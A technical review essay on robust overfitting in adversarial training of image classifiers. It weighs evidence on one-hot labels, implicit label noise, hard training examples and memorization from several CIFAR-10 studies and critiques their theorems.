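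The premise that one-hot labels require full confidence follows from the loss functions, but the argument's other premises need evidence. Both the PGD-AT loss and the TRADES loss reach zero only when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 1 on every permitted version of the image.

### Confidence near the decision boundary

A simple model shows why the appropriate confidence under attack might be lower for some images than for others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Hyungyu Lee, Saehyung Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-class linear classifier that gives the right class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the image's distance from the decision boundary. An attack of size ε reduces d by ε. With ε = 0.8, the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.96 for an image at distance 4, and from 0.73 to 0.55 for an image at distance 1.

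They found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. As they raised the perturbation budget from 0 to 8/255, the distance between the network's prediction and the one-hot label grew markedly for the 10,000 hardest training images but hardly changed for the 10,000 easiest.

A one-hot label sets a target of 1 for both kinds of image. Suppose that only 55% of images like the attacked one belonged to the labelled class, and that the training set held many of them with labels in that proportion. The average cross-entropy would then be lowest when the model gave that class a probability of 0.55, whereas with a single image and a single label it is lowest at a probability of 1.

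The main evidence that attacked images should have less confident labels is the effect of the perturbation budget. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small budgets, which fits the argument because a small change brings few images close to the boundary. Ordinary training also fits one-hot labels almost completely and rarely shows a late decline, so one-hot labels can't be harmful on their own. However, besides making one-hot labels less suitable, a larger budget makes the task harder and allows larger jumps in the gradient. Any explanation in which the attack itself causes the overfitting would predict the same trend.

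### What is the true label of an attacked image?

One objection is that a change of 8/255 is barely visible. If people still see a cat, "cat" with a probability of 1 seems to be the right target. Robust accuracy also counts only the original label as correct.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested whether people can correctly classify attacked images that fool a network. The researchers attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 and collected the 2,629 that a very robust network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified these images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

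An attack within the usual budget can therefore change what a picture shows, but in this test it did so for only about 7% of all images. The share may well be lower in the training runs that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues studied, because attacks on very robust networks are more likely to produce images that also mislead people. The network in the human study had an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.7%, compared with about 48% for the ResNet-18 of Dong and colleagues.

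A weaker form of the premise can still hold. Confidence can reflect how much a network can learn from its training data as well as what the picture shows. A network that classifies only half of all attacked test images correctly is overconfident if it gives its answers a probability of 0.99, even if any person could classify the images easily. In this sense, a correct one-hot label can still express more certainty than the training data justify.

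An overconfident target is a different problem from a mislabelled image. After an attack, a blurred photograph of a cat could be a cat with 60% probability or a dog with 40%. The label "cat" is still the right class, but the target of 1 is too high. If a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the class itself is wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* deals with mislabelled images and shows examples from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

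Yinpeng Dong and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the dataset has wrong labels. But they also show the training images with the highest adversarial loss and remark that the labels of these images "may be wrong", which makes the distinction between wrong labels and overly certain ones less clear. The distinction matters in practice because a softer target would suit the blurred image of a cat, while the mislabeled image of a dog needs a new label.

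### Are the same images always hard?

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested whether the hard images are a stable feature of the dataset. They trained two networks with PGD-AT from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by each network's adversarial loss. Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings was 0.85, meaning about 92% of image pairs came in the same order. The coefficient was 0.78 between a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18, or 89% of pairs.

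This is good evidence that the same images are hard for different networks, but it doesn't explain why. A rare but clear image could also have a high loss in every run, so the rankings don't show that one-hot labels are unsuitable for the hard images.

How many images are too hard also depends on the network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* counts the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a given architecture misclassified, each at its peak robust accuracy. The networks were trained with six methods, using ten random starts for each method. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2 (a small network), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

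Yinpeng Dong and colleagues overstate their case when they call the hard examples with possibly noisy labels "intrinsic of a dataset". The order of difficulty is similar across networks, but a larger network can handle many images that a smaller one cannot. If those images were truly ambiguous after an attack, the larger network could do better on them only by memorizing them.

### Late fitting

Hyungyu Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the network fits hard images late. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training, and tracked the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000 separately. With PGD-AT, when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hardest images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. Both changes were larger at larger perturbation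 budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only slightly.

The timing fits the argument, but the drop in the learning rate could cause both changes independently. Smaller steps let a network fit its training images more closely, and they may also lead it to a sharper solution, which Stutz and colleagues observed at the onset of robust overfitting. Curves alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need to intervene on the hard images, for example by removing them from training. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues found that removing them improved robustness.

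Whether late fitting counts as memorization depends on the definition. Jiaheng Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". By the leave-one-out definition, an image fitted late is memorized if the network would misclassify it without having trained on it.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* offers indirect evidence on this point. It finds that CIFAR-10 training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified but an ordinary network got right had higher leave-one-out scores than the average for their class. The scores came from ordinary networks, but they suggest that the rest of the dataset helps little in classifying these images, so an adversarially trained network that eventually fits them probably has to memorize them too.

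### How fitting bad labels could reduce robustness

The simplest mechanism involves mislabelled images. A network that fits a picture of a dog with the label "cat" must classify at least that point as a cat, and an attacker can push nearby pictures of dogs towards it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* proves a version of this. Suppose the images form clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and the training set includes a wrong label in every cluster. An attack of size 2ρ succeeds on every image in the clusters, against any classifier that fits all the training labels. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training images are enough for every cluster to contain a wrong label with 95% probability.

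The same work illustrates the mechanism with noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, some of them mislabelled. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this to work directly. On average, the distance to the nearest training image with a different label is about 15 times the usual attack budget. An attacker can't push a typical test image onto a mislabelled training image, so a wrong label has to affect the network's predictions much further away to do damage. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) gives a reason this might happen, showing that a model's inductive bias can make label noise much more harmful. It also reports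 that natural labelling errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

Theoretical results for linear models are mixed. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that a linear regression model that fits noisy data with the smallest possible weights can be vulnerable to attack even when its ordinary test error is low. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers can fit noisy labels in adversarial training and still be almost as robust as possible, provided the attack is moderate. Fitting noisy labels therefore doesn't always reduce robustness.

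These results also concern incorrect labels. An overconfident target for the correct class doesn't create a mislabelled point for an attacker to exploit. Raising the probability of "cat" from 0.6 to 0.99 on an attacked image of a cat doesn't change the predicted class, so any harm to other images must come from the weight changes that raise this probability. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues don't trace such an effect, but infer it from the accuracy curves and the success of their remedy.

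### A theorem about implicit label noise

Chengyu Dong and colleagues formalize the argument. They treat the label of an image x as a random draw from a true label distribution, P(Y|x). An attack changes the image to x′, which may have a different true distribution, but training keeps the original label. They call this mismatch implicit label noise.

The mismatch is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a clean image is a cat with probability 0.95 and a dog with probability 0.05, and an attack changes these to 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.15.

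Lemma 4.1 gives a minimum for how far an attack moves the true distribution. It considers a single step that directly lowers the true probability of the labelled class:

distance ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − p) · σmin/L − (ε²/4) · σmax

Here p is the true probability of the labelled class on the clean image, and L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this probability. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues, σmin and σmax, describe how strongly the probability curves in different directions. The proof compares the image with the nearest point where the labelled class has a probability of 1. The slope is zero at that point, so if the probability curves enough, its slope at the image must be noticeable, and the attack can follow that slope to lower the probability.

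Lemma 4.2 converts the distance into wrong labels. If assigned labels and true labels follow different distributions, they must disagree at least as often as the distance between the distributions, apart from a sampling error. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this error is about 0.006. Theorem 4.3 combines the two lemmas:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σmin/L − (ε²/4) · σmax − sampling error

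where q is the average of p over the training set. The first term grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. This agrees with the experiments of Chengyu Dong and colleagues, in which robust overfitting disappeared at small budgets and also when they trained only on the clearest images.

The assumption about the Hessian is very strong because it requires the probability to curve in every direction. If some combination of the 3,072 colour values has no effect on the label, σmin is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes positive eigenvalues, which describe a function that curves upwards like a bowl, whereas a probability curves downwards around its maximum. Treating σmin as the size of the curvature, whatever its sign, avoids this contradiction, but the assumption still rules out flat directions.

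Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem's lower bound on label noise is small. The bound rises and then falls as the budget grows, because its negative term grows with ε². Since the slope of the probability can't exceed L, a short calculation not in the paper shows that the bound never exceeds (1 − q)/4. If q, the average true probability for the clean training images, is 0.98, the lower bound on the share of wrong labels is at most 0.5% at any budget. The actual share could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

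Theorem 4.3 also assumes that the attack uses the true distribution, which nobody knows. Theorem 4.5 covers attacks on a trained network. Its lower bound on label noise is the change in the network's prediction minus an allowance for the difference between predictions and true probabilities. If L′ limits how fast the predictions can change, the allowance for ten classes is at least 2.8 · L′ · ε, but an attack of size ε can change the prediction by at most L′ · ε. The bound is therefore always negative and does not guarantee any label noise for a real network.

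### Does a 10% shift act like 10% wrong labels?

Chengyu Dong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example that needs only Lemma 4.2. They consider many copies of one image whose label is certain, and an attack that reduces the true probability of that label to 90%. With 1,000 attacked copies of a cat, the true distribution would label about 900 "cat" and give the other 100 different labels. Training labels all 1,000 "cat", so about 10% of the labels are wrong. The example assumes the drop to 90%, which doesn't follow from Lemma 4.1 because the lemma's bound is zero or negative when the clean label is certain.

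The count is right, but this noise affects the network differently from 10% ordinary label noise. If 100 of the 1,000 copies had other labels, the average cross-entropy would be lowest when the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, which is the true value. With all 1,000 labelled "cat", the cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 1. Implicit label noise therefore makes the network too confident, whereas ordinary label noise makes it less confident unless it can tell the images apart and memorize the exceptions.

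*NoiLIn* (2021) reports that deliberately adding wrong labels during adversarial training reduces robust overfitting. If every kind of label noise caused robust overfitting, adding wrong labels should increase it. The argument about one-hot labels may help explain the result, because wrong labels could counteract overconfidence, but *NoiLIn* itself offers only an intuitive explanation.

### Training on fixed images

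Chengyu Dong and colleagues' experiments support their account better than the theorem does. The researchers attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a robust ResNet-18, and kept the original labels. They then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs with standard training. When the attack budget was 16/255, the network clearly overfitted and later recovered, unlike in their run on unmodified images.

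As a control, they added Gaussian noise to the images instead of attacking them. They used noise as large as 80/255, to make the task about as hard as with the attacked images. Again there was no overfitting.

The result with fixed attacked images shows that a network can overfit in this way without an attack that adapts during training. The result with Gaussian noise shows that large perturbations don't always cause overfitting. However, the two training sets may differ in more than their true label distributions. Attacks tend to add faint patterns that networks associate with other classes, while Gaussian noise does not. A network trained on attacked cats may learn to associate a faint ship pattern with the label "cat", and then misclassify test images where the pattern indicates a ship. This could happen even if every attacked cat still looked exactly like a cat, so the experiment doesn't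 establish that the labels became less accurate. The experiment also used twice the usual perturbation budget, which makes real changes in appearance more likely.

### Why does PGD-AT overfit more than TRADES?

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found that TRADES can memorize completely random labels and PGD-AT can't, but that PGD-AT loses far more robust accuracy after its peak, on SVHN (7.5 points against 2.5 for TRADES) as well as on CIFAR-10. This seems to be the opposite of what we might expect if memorizing labels caused robust overfitting.

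The contradiction largely disappears when only some of the labels are bad. PGD-AT failed when 80% or more of the labels were random, but the one-hot hypothesis requires far less noise than that. With true labels, PGD-AT can fit almost all the attacked training images, including the hard ones. Its failure on random labels also seems to start early in training, long before robust overfitting begins.

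An experiment in *How benign is benign overfitting?* confirms that adversarial training can fit a lot of noise. The experiment gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and about 8,100 of these 9,000 labels would have been wrong. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The paper presents this as evidence that robust training avoids memorizing noise, but the network fitted almost nine in ten of the wrong labels.

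This explains how PGD-AT can overfit, but not why it overfits more than TRADES. TRADES may overfit less because its target for the attacked image is the network's prediction on the clean image, whose confidence can be well below 1.

The earlier image has a probability of 0.73, or 0.55 under attack. If training can only scale the network's scores up or down, the PGD-AT loss falls whenever the scores grow. The TRADES loss, with β = 6, falls as the scores shrink, until the two probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.52. The scores would have to grow to more than ten times their original size to give a lower loss than this. TRADES can therefore leave a hard image at low confidence, while PGD-AT keeps pushing the confidence towards 1, which fits the one-hot hypothesis well.

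The explanation is incomplete, though, because PGD-AT doesn't always overfit more than TRADES. When Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, TRADES lost 4.2 points and PGD-AT lost 3.1, even though TRADES uses the same softer targets in that setting.

### What the random-label experiment contributes

A network trained with TRADES can fit 50,000 random labels under attack, so it should have enough capacity to fit a few thousand unsuitable ones. This makes the one-hot hypothesis possible, but it doesn't show that networks memorize hard images when the labels are true. It also doesn't show that such memorization makes networks less robust, because a network trained on completely random labels has no real robustness on new images to lose.

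Random labels are also wrong for most images, while the one-hot hypothesis is about excessive confidence in the right class. The runs with partly random labels resemble robust overfitting more closely, because test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noise. But those runs still included wrong labels, so a similar curve with true labels could have a different cause.

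## Which training examples cause the damage

Networks fit hard training images at about the time robust overfitting begins, but accuracy curves can't show that one causes the other. Two studies tested the link by removing or relabelling chosen images and retraining. Both found that hard images cause damage, and that they cause about as much with correct labels as with random ones. Other researchers, using a different measure of difficulty, had blamed images that the network fits well.

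### Removing hard and easy images

Using their difficulty ranking of the CIFAR-10 training images, Hyungyu Lee and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-AT, leaving out either the 10,000 hardest images or the 10,000 easiest. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack designed to run quickly. The results, in percent, were:

| Images removed | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
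|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hard images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, even though adversarial training usually benefits from more data. Natural accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so the network does learn something about unmodified pictures from the hard images.

Removing more than about 20% of the images made robust accuracy decline again. Removing the 5,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and by 0.7 points at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255. Robust overfitting also fades at small budgets.

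Hyungyu Lee and colleagues also tested the networks on the 5,000 hardest images. A network that had trained on these images correctly classified up to 100% of them under attack, while a network that had never seen them correctly classified 0%. A network could correctly classify many of the easy images under attack without having trained on them.

This is close to leave-one-out memorization, with two differences. The experiment removed 5,000 images at once, including any hard images that might have helped the network with similar ones. The ranking also selected images that networks had often got wrong, so a low score on them was likely from the start. Even so, the jump from 0% to 100% leaves little doubt that the network fits these images individually.

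### Hard images are not simply mislabelled

If most of the hard images had wrong labels, a network trained only on them would learn very little. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 hard or 10,000 easy images alone and measured their test accuracy, in percent:

| Training attack | Easy images, natural | Easy images, robust | Hard images, natural | Hard images, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
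| None | 78.46 | – | 77.60 | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Without an attack, the hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones, so most of their labels must be right. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the network trained on hard images did worse under attack than random guessing. The hard images evidently contain patterns that identify the class, but an attacker can easily override those patterns.

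Li and colleagues conclude in their survey of memorization that memorizing atypical images (valid but unusual members of their class) helps ordinary generalization but can weaken adversarial robustness. The pruning results fit this trade-off and suggest that many of the hard images are atypical.

### Scrambling the labels

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung tested whether the labels of hard images matter. Their "robustly unlearnable set" contains the 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 of their ResNet-18 networks misclassified under ten-step PGD. They shuffled the labels within this set, left all other labels unchanged, and trained a new ResNet-18 with PGD-AT.

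The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels. Robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the true labels. When Hongsin Lee and Chung instead shuffled the labels of the same number of images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, robust test accuracy was much lower.

Hyungyu Lee and colleagues ran nearly the same test with their own ranking of difficulty and a larger network. They gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images and also trained networks without those images. These are the accuracies at the end of training, in percent:

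| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | PGD-AT, natural | PGD-AT, robust | TRADES, natural | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82 | 46.07 | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 | 82.11 | 46.15 |
| Removed | 85.99 | 48.81 | 84.71 | 48.78 |

With PGD-AT, replacing the true labels of these images with random ones lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing the images raised it by 2.7 points. The harm therefore comes almost entirely from making the network fit these images, whatever their labels.

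Hongsin Lee and Chung conclude that fitting the unlearnable set is practically equivalent to fitting random noise. This is true of robust accuracy but not in general. In the experiment by Hyungyu Lee and colleagues, random labels lowered natural accuracy by 4.5 points with PGD-AT, so the true labels contained useful information.

Wrong labels also do a lot of damage on easy images. An easy image of a cat has patterns that many other cat images share, so labeling it "ship" contradicts what the network learns from those images. A hard image shares few robust patterns with the rest of its class, so a wrong label on it conflicts with little that the network could use to resist an attack.

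### Is excessive confidence the problem?

The relabelling experiments suggest that hard images do damage because one-hot labels force the network to become confident about images it can't classify robustly, rather than because the labels are wrong. If wrong labels were the cause, random labels should have made the damage much worse, but they did about as much harm as the original labels. This is evidence against the explanation of Chengyu Dong and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting mainly to label noise.

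When a network fits a hard image, it both assigns the image to the labelled class and becomes confident in that classification. Both still happen when the network fits scrambled labels, so scrambling the labels can't show which one causes the harm.

A further experiment by Hyungyu Lee and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They kept the hard images and their correct labels but lowered the target probability for the labelled class from 1 to 0.9, dividing the rest among the other classes. Robust accuracy improved about as much as it did when they removed the images, and natural accuracy fell less. The same change to the labels of easy images made robust accuracy worse. (Their proposed remedy, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, softens each label according to how hard the image is.)

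This is good evidence that training the model toward full confidence contributes to the damage. It doesn't show that this is the only cause, because a softer target also changes how strongly each image affects the weights throughout the rest of training.

### Data or network size?

Hongsin Lee and Chung argue that being unlearnable is a property of the data and the network together. The set is smaller for larger networks, and it also depends heavily on the attack. For a ResNet-18, the counts were:

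| Perturbation budget | Misclassified by all 60 networks | Classified correctly by all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 36,654 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 31,025 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 26,242 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 18,357 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, almost no training examples are unlearnable, which could explain why robust overfitting is weak or absent at small budgets. The training set contains the same images at every budget, so their content alone can't make them unlearnable.

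Larger networks may not be learning the images that smaller ones can't. With PGD-AT, all ten ResNet-18 networks missed the same 8,360 images, while all ten WRN-34-10 networks missed only 2,608 in common. But these counts come from each network at its peak robust test accuracy, and by then a large network may already have memorized some hard images. Hongsin Lee and Chung also trained both kinds of network to copy the softer predictions of a robust teacher network. With one such teacher, the counts were 10,464 and 9,682, so the larger network had little advantage.

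One explanation is that the larger network fits hard images early only when it is trained on one-hot labels. Another is that both networks learned the teacher's mistakes. Either way, the number of unlearnable images depends on the training targets as well as network size.

The size of the unlearnable set is a poor predictor of how much accuracy different networks lose to robust overfitting. The set for a WRN-34-10 is less than a third as large as the set for a ResNet-18, but in the early-stopping comparison by Chengyu Dong and colleagues, the WRN-34-10 lost 6.3 points after its peak and a pre-activation ResNet-18 lost 5.9.

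Within one architecture, the number of unlearnable images affects robust overfitting. Hongsin Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share rose, the robust test accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD-AT fell further, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

### A network that can't see the useful feature

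Hongsin Lee and Chung also prove that a few unlearnable examples can ruin a simplified network. Each input in their model consists of several patches of d numbers each, and its label y is +1 or −1. One patch contains the signal, which is αyu for a learnable example and αyv for an unlearnable one, where α is the signal strength and u and v are perpendicular directions. The other patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label.

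The network has two layers and a set of filters w₁, …, wₘ. Its output is the sum of the cubed responses of every filter to every patch:

f(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩³

The sign of the network's output gives the predicted class. In the model, every filter stays orthogonal to v, so the network can't detect the signal in an unlearnable example.

Theorem 4.7 compares adversarial training with and without such examples. Training proceeds as follows:

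1. At least one filter aligns with u. The cube speeds this up, because the gradient grows with the square of the filter's response.
2. The network becomes confident about the learnable examples, so their gradients fade. If there are no other examples, the filters' responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and the robust test error tends to zero.
3. If there are a few unlearnable examples, their loss stays high because the network can't see v. Their gradients persist, and the only thing left to fit is the noise in their other patches. The filters align with that noise until the network has memorized at least one example.
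4. On a new learnable input, an attacker can then use the memorized noise direction to overpower the signal u. The robust test error is at least about one half.

The model explains the relabelling experiments. Because the network cannot detect v, an unlearnable example is effectively pure noise, and its true label is no easier to fit than a random one. The theorem also predicts damage to ordinary test inputs, which occurs in real networks. With PGD-AT, 10.2% of test images withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.3% withstood it only at the last.

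But the theorem assumes that the network can't use v, so it doesn't explain why some images are unlearnable. It also allows very few unlearnable images, at most on the order of log d, and requires d to be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. With 50,000 training images, each patch would need about 2.5 billion numbers. The effect may not need such extreme conditions, because it also appeared in a simulation with 200 examples and patches of 100 numbers.

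A more serious limitation is that the attack can change only the signal patch during training but can change every patch at test time. In the simulation, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the attack budget was 0.5, so an attack that could change the noise during training could cancel about 79% of the noise values and weaken the rest. This would make the noise very hard to memorize.

PGD can change every pixel of a real image during training, yet the network still fits the hard images almost perfectly, so it must be using details that survive the attack. Such details exist, because CIFAR-10 images typically differ from their nearest neighbours in other classes by many times the usual perturbation budget.

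### A feature that is robust only in training

The model of Hyungyu Lee and colleagues includes such a detail, which they call a memorization feature. They use a linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. Every input has one robust feature, many non-robust ones and one memorization feature. The table gives each feature's average value for class +1; for class −1, the signs are reversed:

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
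|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Each non-robust | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorization | 0 | η | βη |

An attacker can shift each feature by ε, where βη < ε < η. This is enough to reverse the average value of a non-robust feature but not that of a robust one. Adversarial training therefore gives the non-robust features a weight of zero. With m normal and n hard training examples, the other two weights are

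robust: m/√(m² + n²)  memorization: n/√(m² + n²)

With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, these are 0.97 and 0.24. The memorization feature helps classify new hard examples when they are not attacked. Under attack, its average value changes sign and the classifier does worse than guessing. Theorem 7 states that adding hard training examples increases natural accuracy on new hard examples and decreases robust accuracy on them, similar to the trade-off in the pruning experiment.

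Theorem 6 states that hard training examples also reduce accuracy on normal test examples. The proof relies on the classifier's bias, a fixed number b added to every score. As the robust feature's weight falls, the bias has more influence on the prediction. If b is zero, as one would expect with two equally common classes, the hard examples do not affect accuracy on normal ones.

Even with a substantial bias, the effect is small. If b = 0.5 and the robust feature still averages 1 after the attack, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.2% to 81.1%. The model therefore can't explain why real networks stop classifying so many test images correctly under attack.

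The model also assumes the most important fact, that the memorization feature is robust on training images and fragile on new ones. It describes the contrast between 100% and 0% accuracy on hard images well, but doesn't derive that contrast from how networks learn.

### The case against small-loss images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They noticed that when the attack is weak and robust overfitting is absent, most training images have a small loss. When the attack is strong, some images have a small loss and others a large one. To find out which group causes the overfitting, they removed the small-loss and large-loss images in turn, using a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

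Robust overfitting remained substantial when large-loss images were removed at about epoch 100, just before it normally begins, but it disappeared when small-loss images were removed from the start of training onward. These results were presented as evidence against the view of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues that large-loss images are responsible.

Yu and colleagues then split the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes so robust that the attacks on some images are too weak to be useful, and that training on them does harm.

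Their own result casts doubt on this explanation and fits late memorization better. If weak attacks were the problem, images whose loss is small from early on should be at least as harmful, because the network resists attacks on them for longer.

Removing small-loss images can also make a network look more robust than it is. Lin and colleagues removed training images once the network was confident about their unmodified versions. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD was 52.5%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary PGD-AT. Against AutoAttack, its accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 42.7% for PGD-AT.

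One of the remedies that Yu and colleagues designed to test their account has the same problem. It scales up the loss of small-loss images to a minimum value. Accuracy against twenty-step PGD stayed at 56.9% until the end of training, but this hardly counts as a cure for robust overfitting, because the best accuracy against AutoAttack was 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for PGD-AT.

Removing hard images doesn't produce this illusion. When Hyungyu Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images, accuracy against PGD fell from 56.4% to 56.2%, but accuracy against the stronger Adaptive Auto Attack rose from 51.8% to 52.6%. The evidence that hard images cause damage is therefore more reliable than the evidence from removing well-fitted ones.

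A different remedy by Yu and colleagues does hold up against AutoAttack. During training, it shifts the network's weights to increase the loss of small-loss images. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), a network trained this way for 200 epochs gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training data. Although the remedy targets images by their small loss, it therefore also keeps the network from fitting the training data confidently.

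### The same image can be hard and have a small loss

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured difficulty at different points in training. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues counted a network's errors throughout training. Hongsin Lee and Chung recorded errors at the peak of robust test accuracy. Yu and colleagues used the current loss, which changes as the network learns.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.15 to the correct class of an attacked image at epoch 90 and 0.80 at epoch 120, so the loss falls from 1.90 to 0.22. The image counts as hard because the network got it wrong for most of training. But its loss became small after the learning rate dropped, which also puts it in the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful.

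The losses called "small" can also be fairly large. In their remedies, Yu and colleagues use a loss threshold of 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class. An image can have a loss below this threshold even when the network gives another class a higher probability.

Some evidence supports counting errors over time as a measure of memorization. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between such a count and the consistency score, which reflects how often networks classify an example correctly without having trained on it. A single loss measurement late in training can't distinguish an image the network learned early from one it has just memorized.

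Lin and colleagues found the same distinction in ordinary training. They use "over-memorization" to describe a network suddenly becoming highly confident on certain training images and then persistently remembering them. Training on every image gave a test error of 4.84% on CIFAR-10. Removing the images that became high-confidence late reduced the error to 4.42%, but removing those that had been high-confidence earlier raised it to 5.57%. When they removed both groups from training, the loss on the late ones barely increased. They made this comparison only in ordinary training, and the gain was less than half a percentage point, so it supports the account of late memorization only indirectly.

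Timing doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Yu and colleagues found that removing large-loss images at epoch 100 didn't stop the overfitting. The hardest images still have a large loss at that point, so removing them should have stopped the overfitting if hard images caused all of it.

About two thirds of the fall from best to final robust accuracy seems to remain when the hardest images are removed. With all images, the best robust accuracy in Hyungyu Lee and colleagues' pruning experiment was 51.8%, and the final accuracy in their relabelling experiment was 46.1%, a difference of 5.7 points. Without the 5,000 hardest images, they were 52.6% and 48.8%, a difference of 3.8 points. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. Hongsin Lee and Chung therefore go too far in calling their unlearnable set the primary driver of robust overfitting.

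Images of intermediate difficulty could account for some of the remainder. The network may classify them with low confidence before the learning rate drops and fit them closely afterwards, so a rule that removes only the images with the largest losses would keep them. Counting how many of the late small-loss images are in each study's hard set would show how much the studies are describing the same images.

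## Explanations that do not rest on labels

Removing the hardest training images seems to leave much of robust overfitting in place, so unsuitable labels may not be the whole cause. Other proposed causes are the solution that training converges to, the drop in the learning rate, the goal of the attack and the size of the network. Some of these explanations lead to predictions that do not follow from the one-hot hypothesis, while others turn out to depend on one-hot labels.

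### Overfitting without label noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that a linear model can lose robustness by fitting its training data exactly, even when every label is correct. In their regression problem, each target is an exact linear function of the input, with true weights θ*. When there are more input dimensions than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest norm. The attacker may change an input only in directions that leave its true target the same, so every target stays correct under attack.

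The learned weights can have the wrong size along θ*, or they can respond to irrelevant directions perpendicular to it. If a and b are the squares of these two errors, then

ordinary error = a + b

error under attack = a + (1 + ε²) · b + √(8ε² · b · (a + b)/π)

The attack can exploit only the irrelevant weights, so b counts for more under attack. A penalty on the size of the weights, which acts much like early stopping, reduces b but increases a. With twice as many inputs as examples and ε = 0.4, the theorem gives these values:

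| Weight penalty | a | b | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

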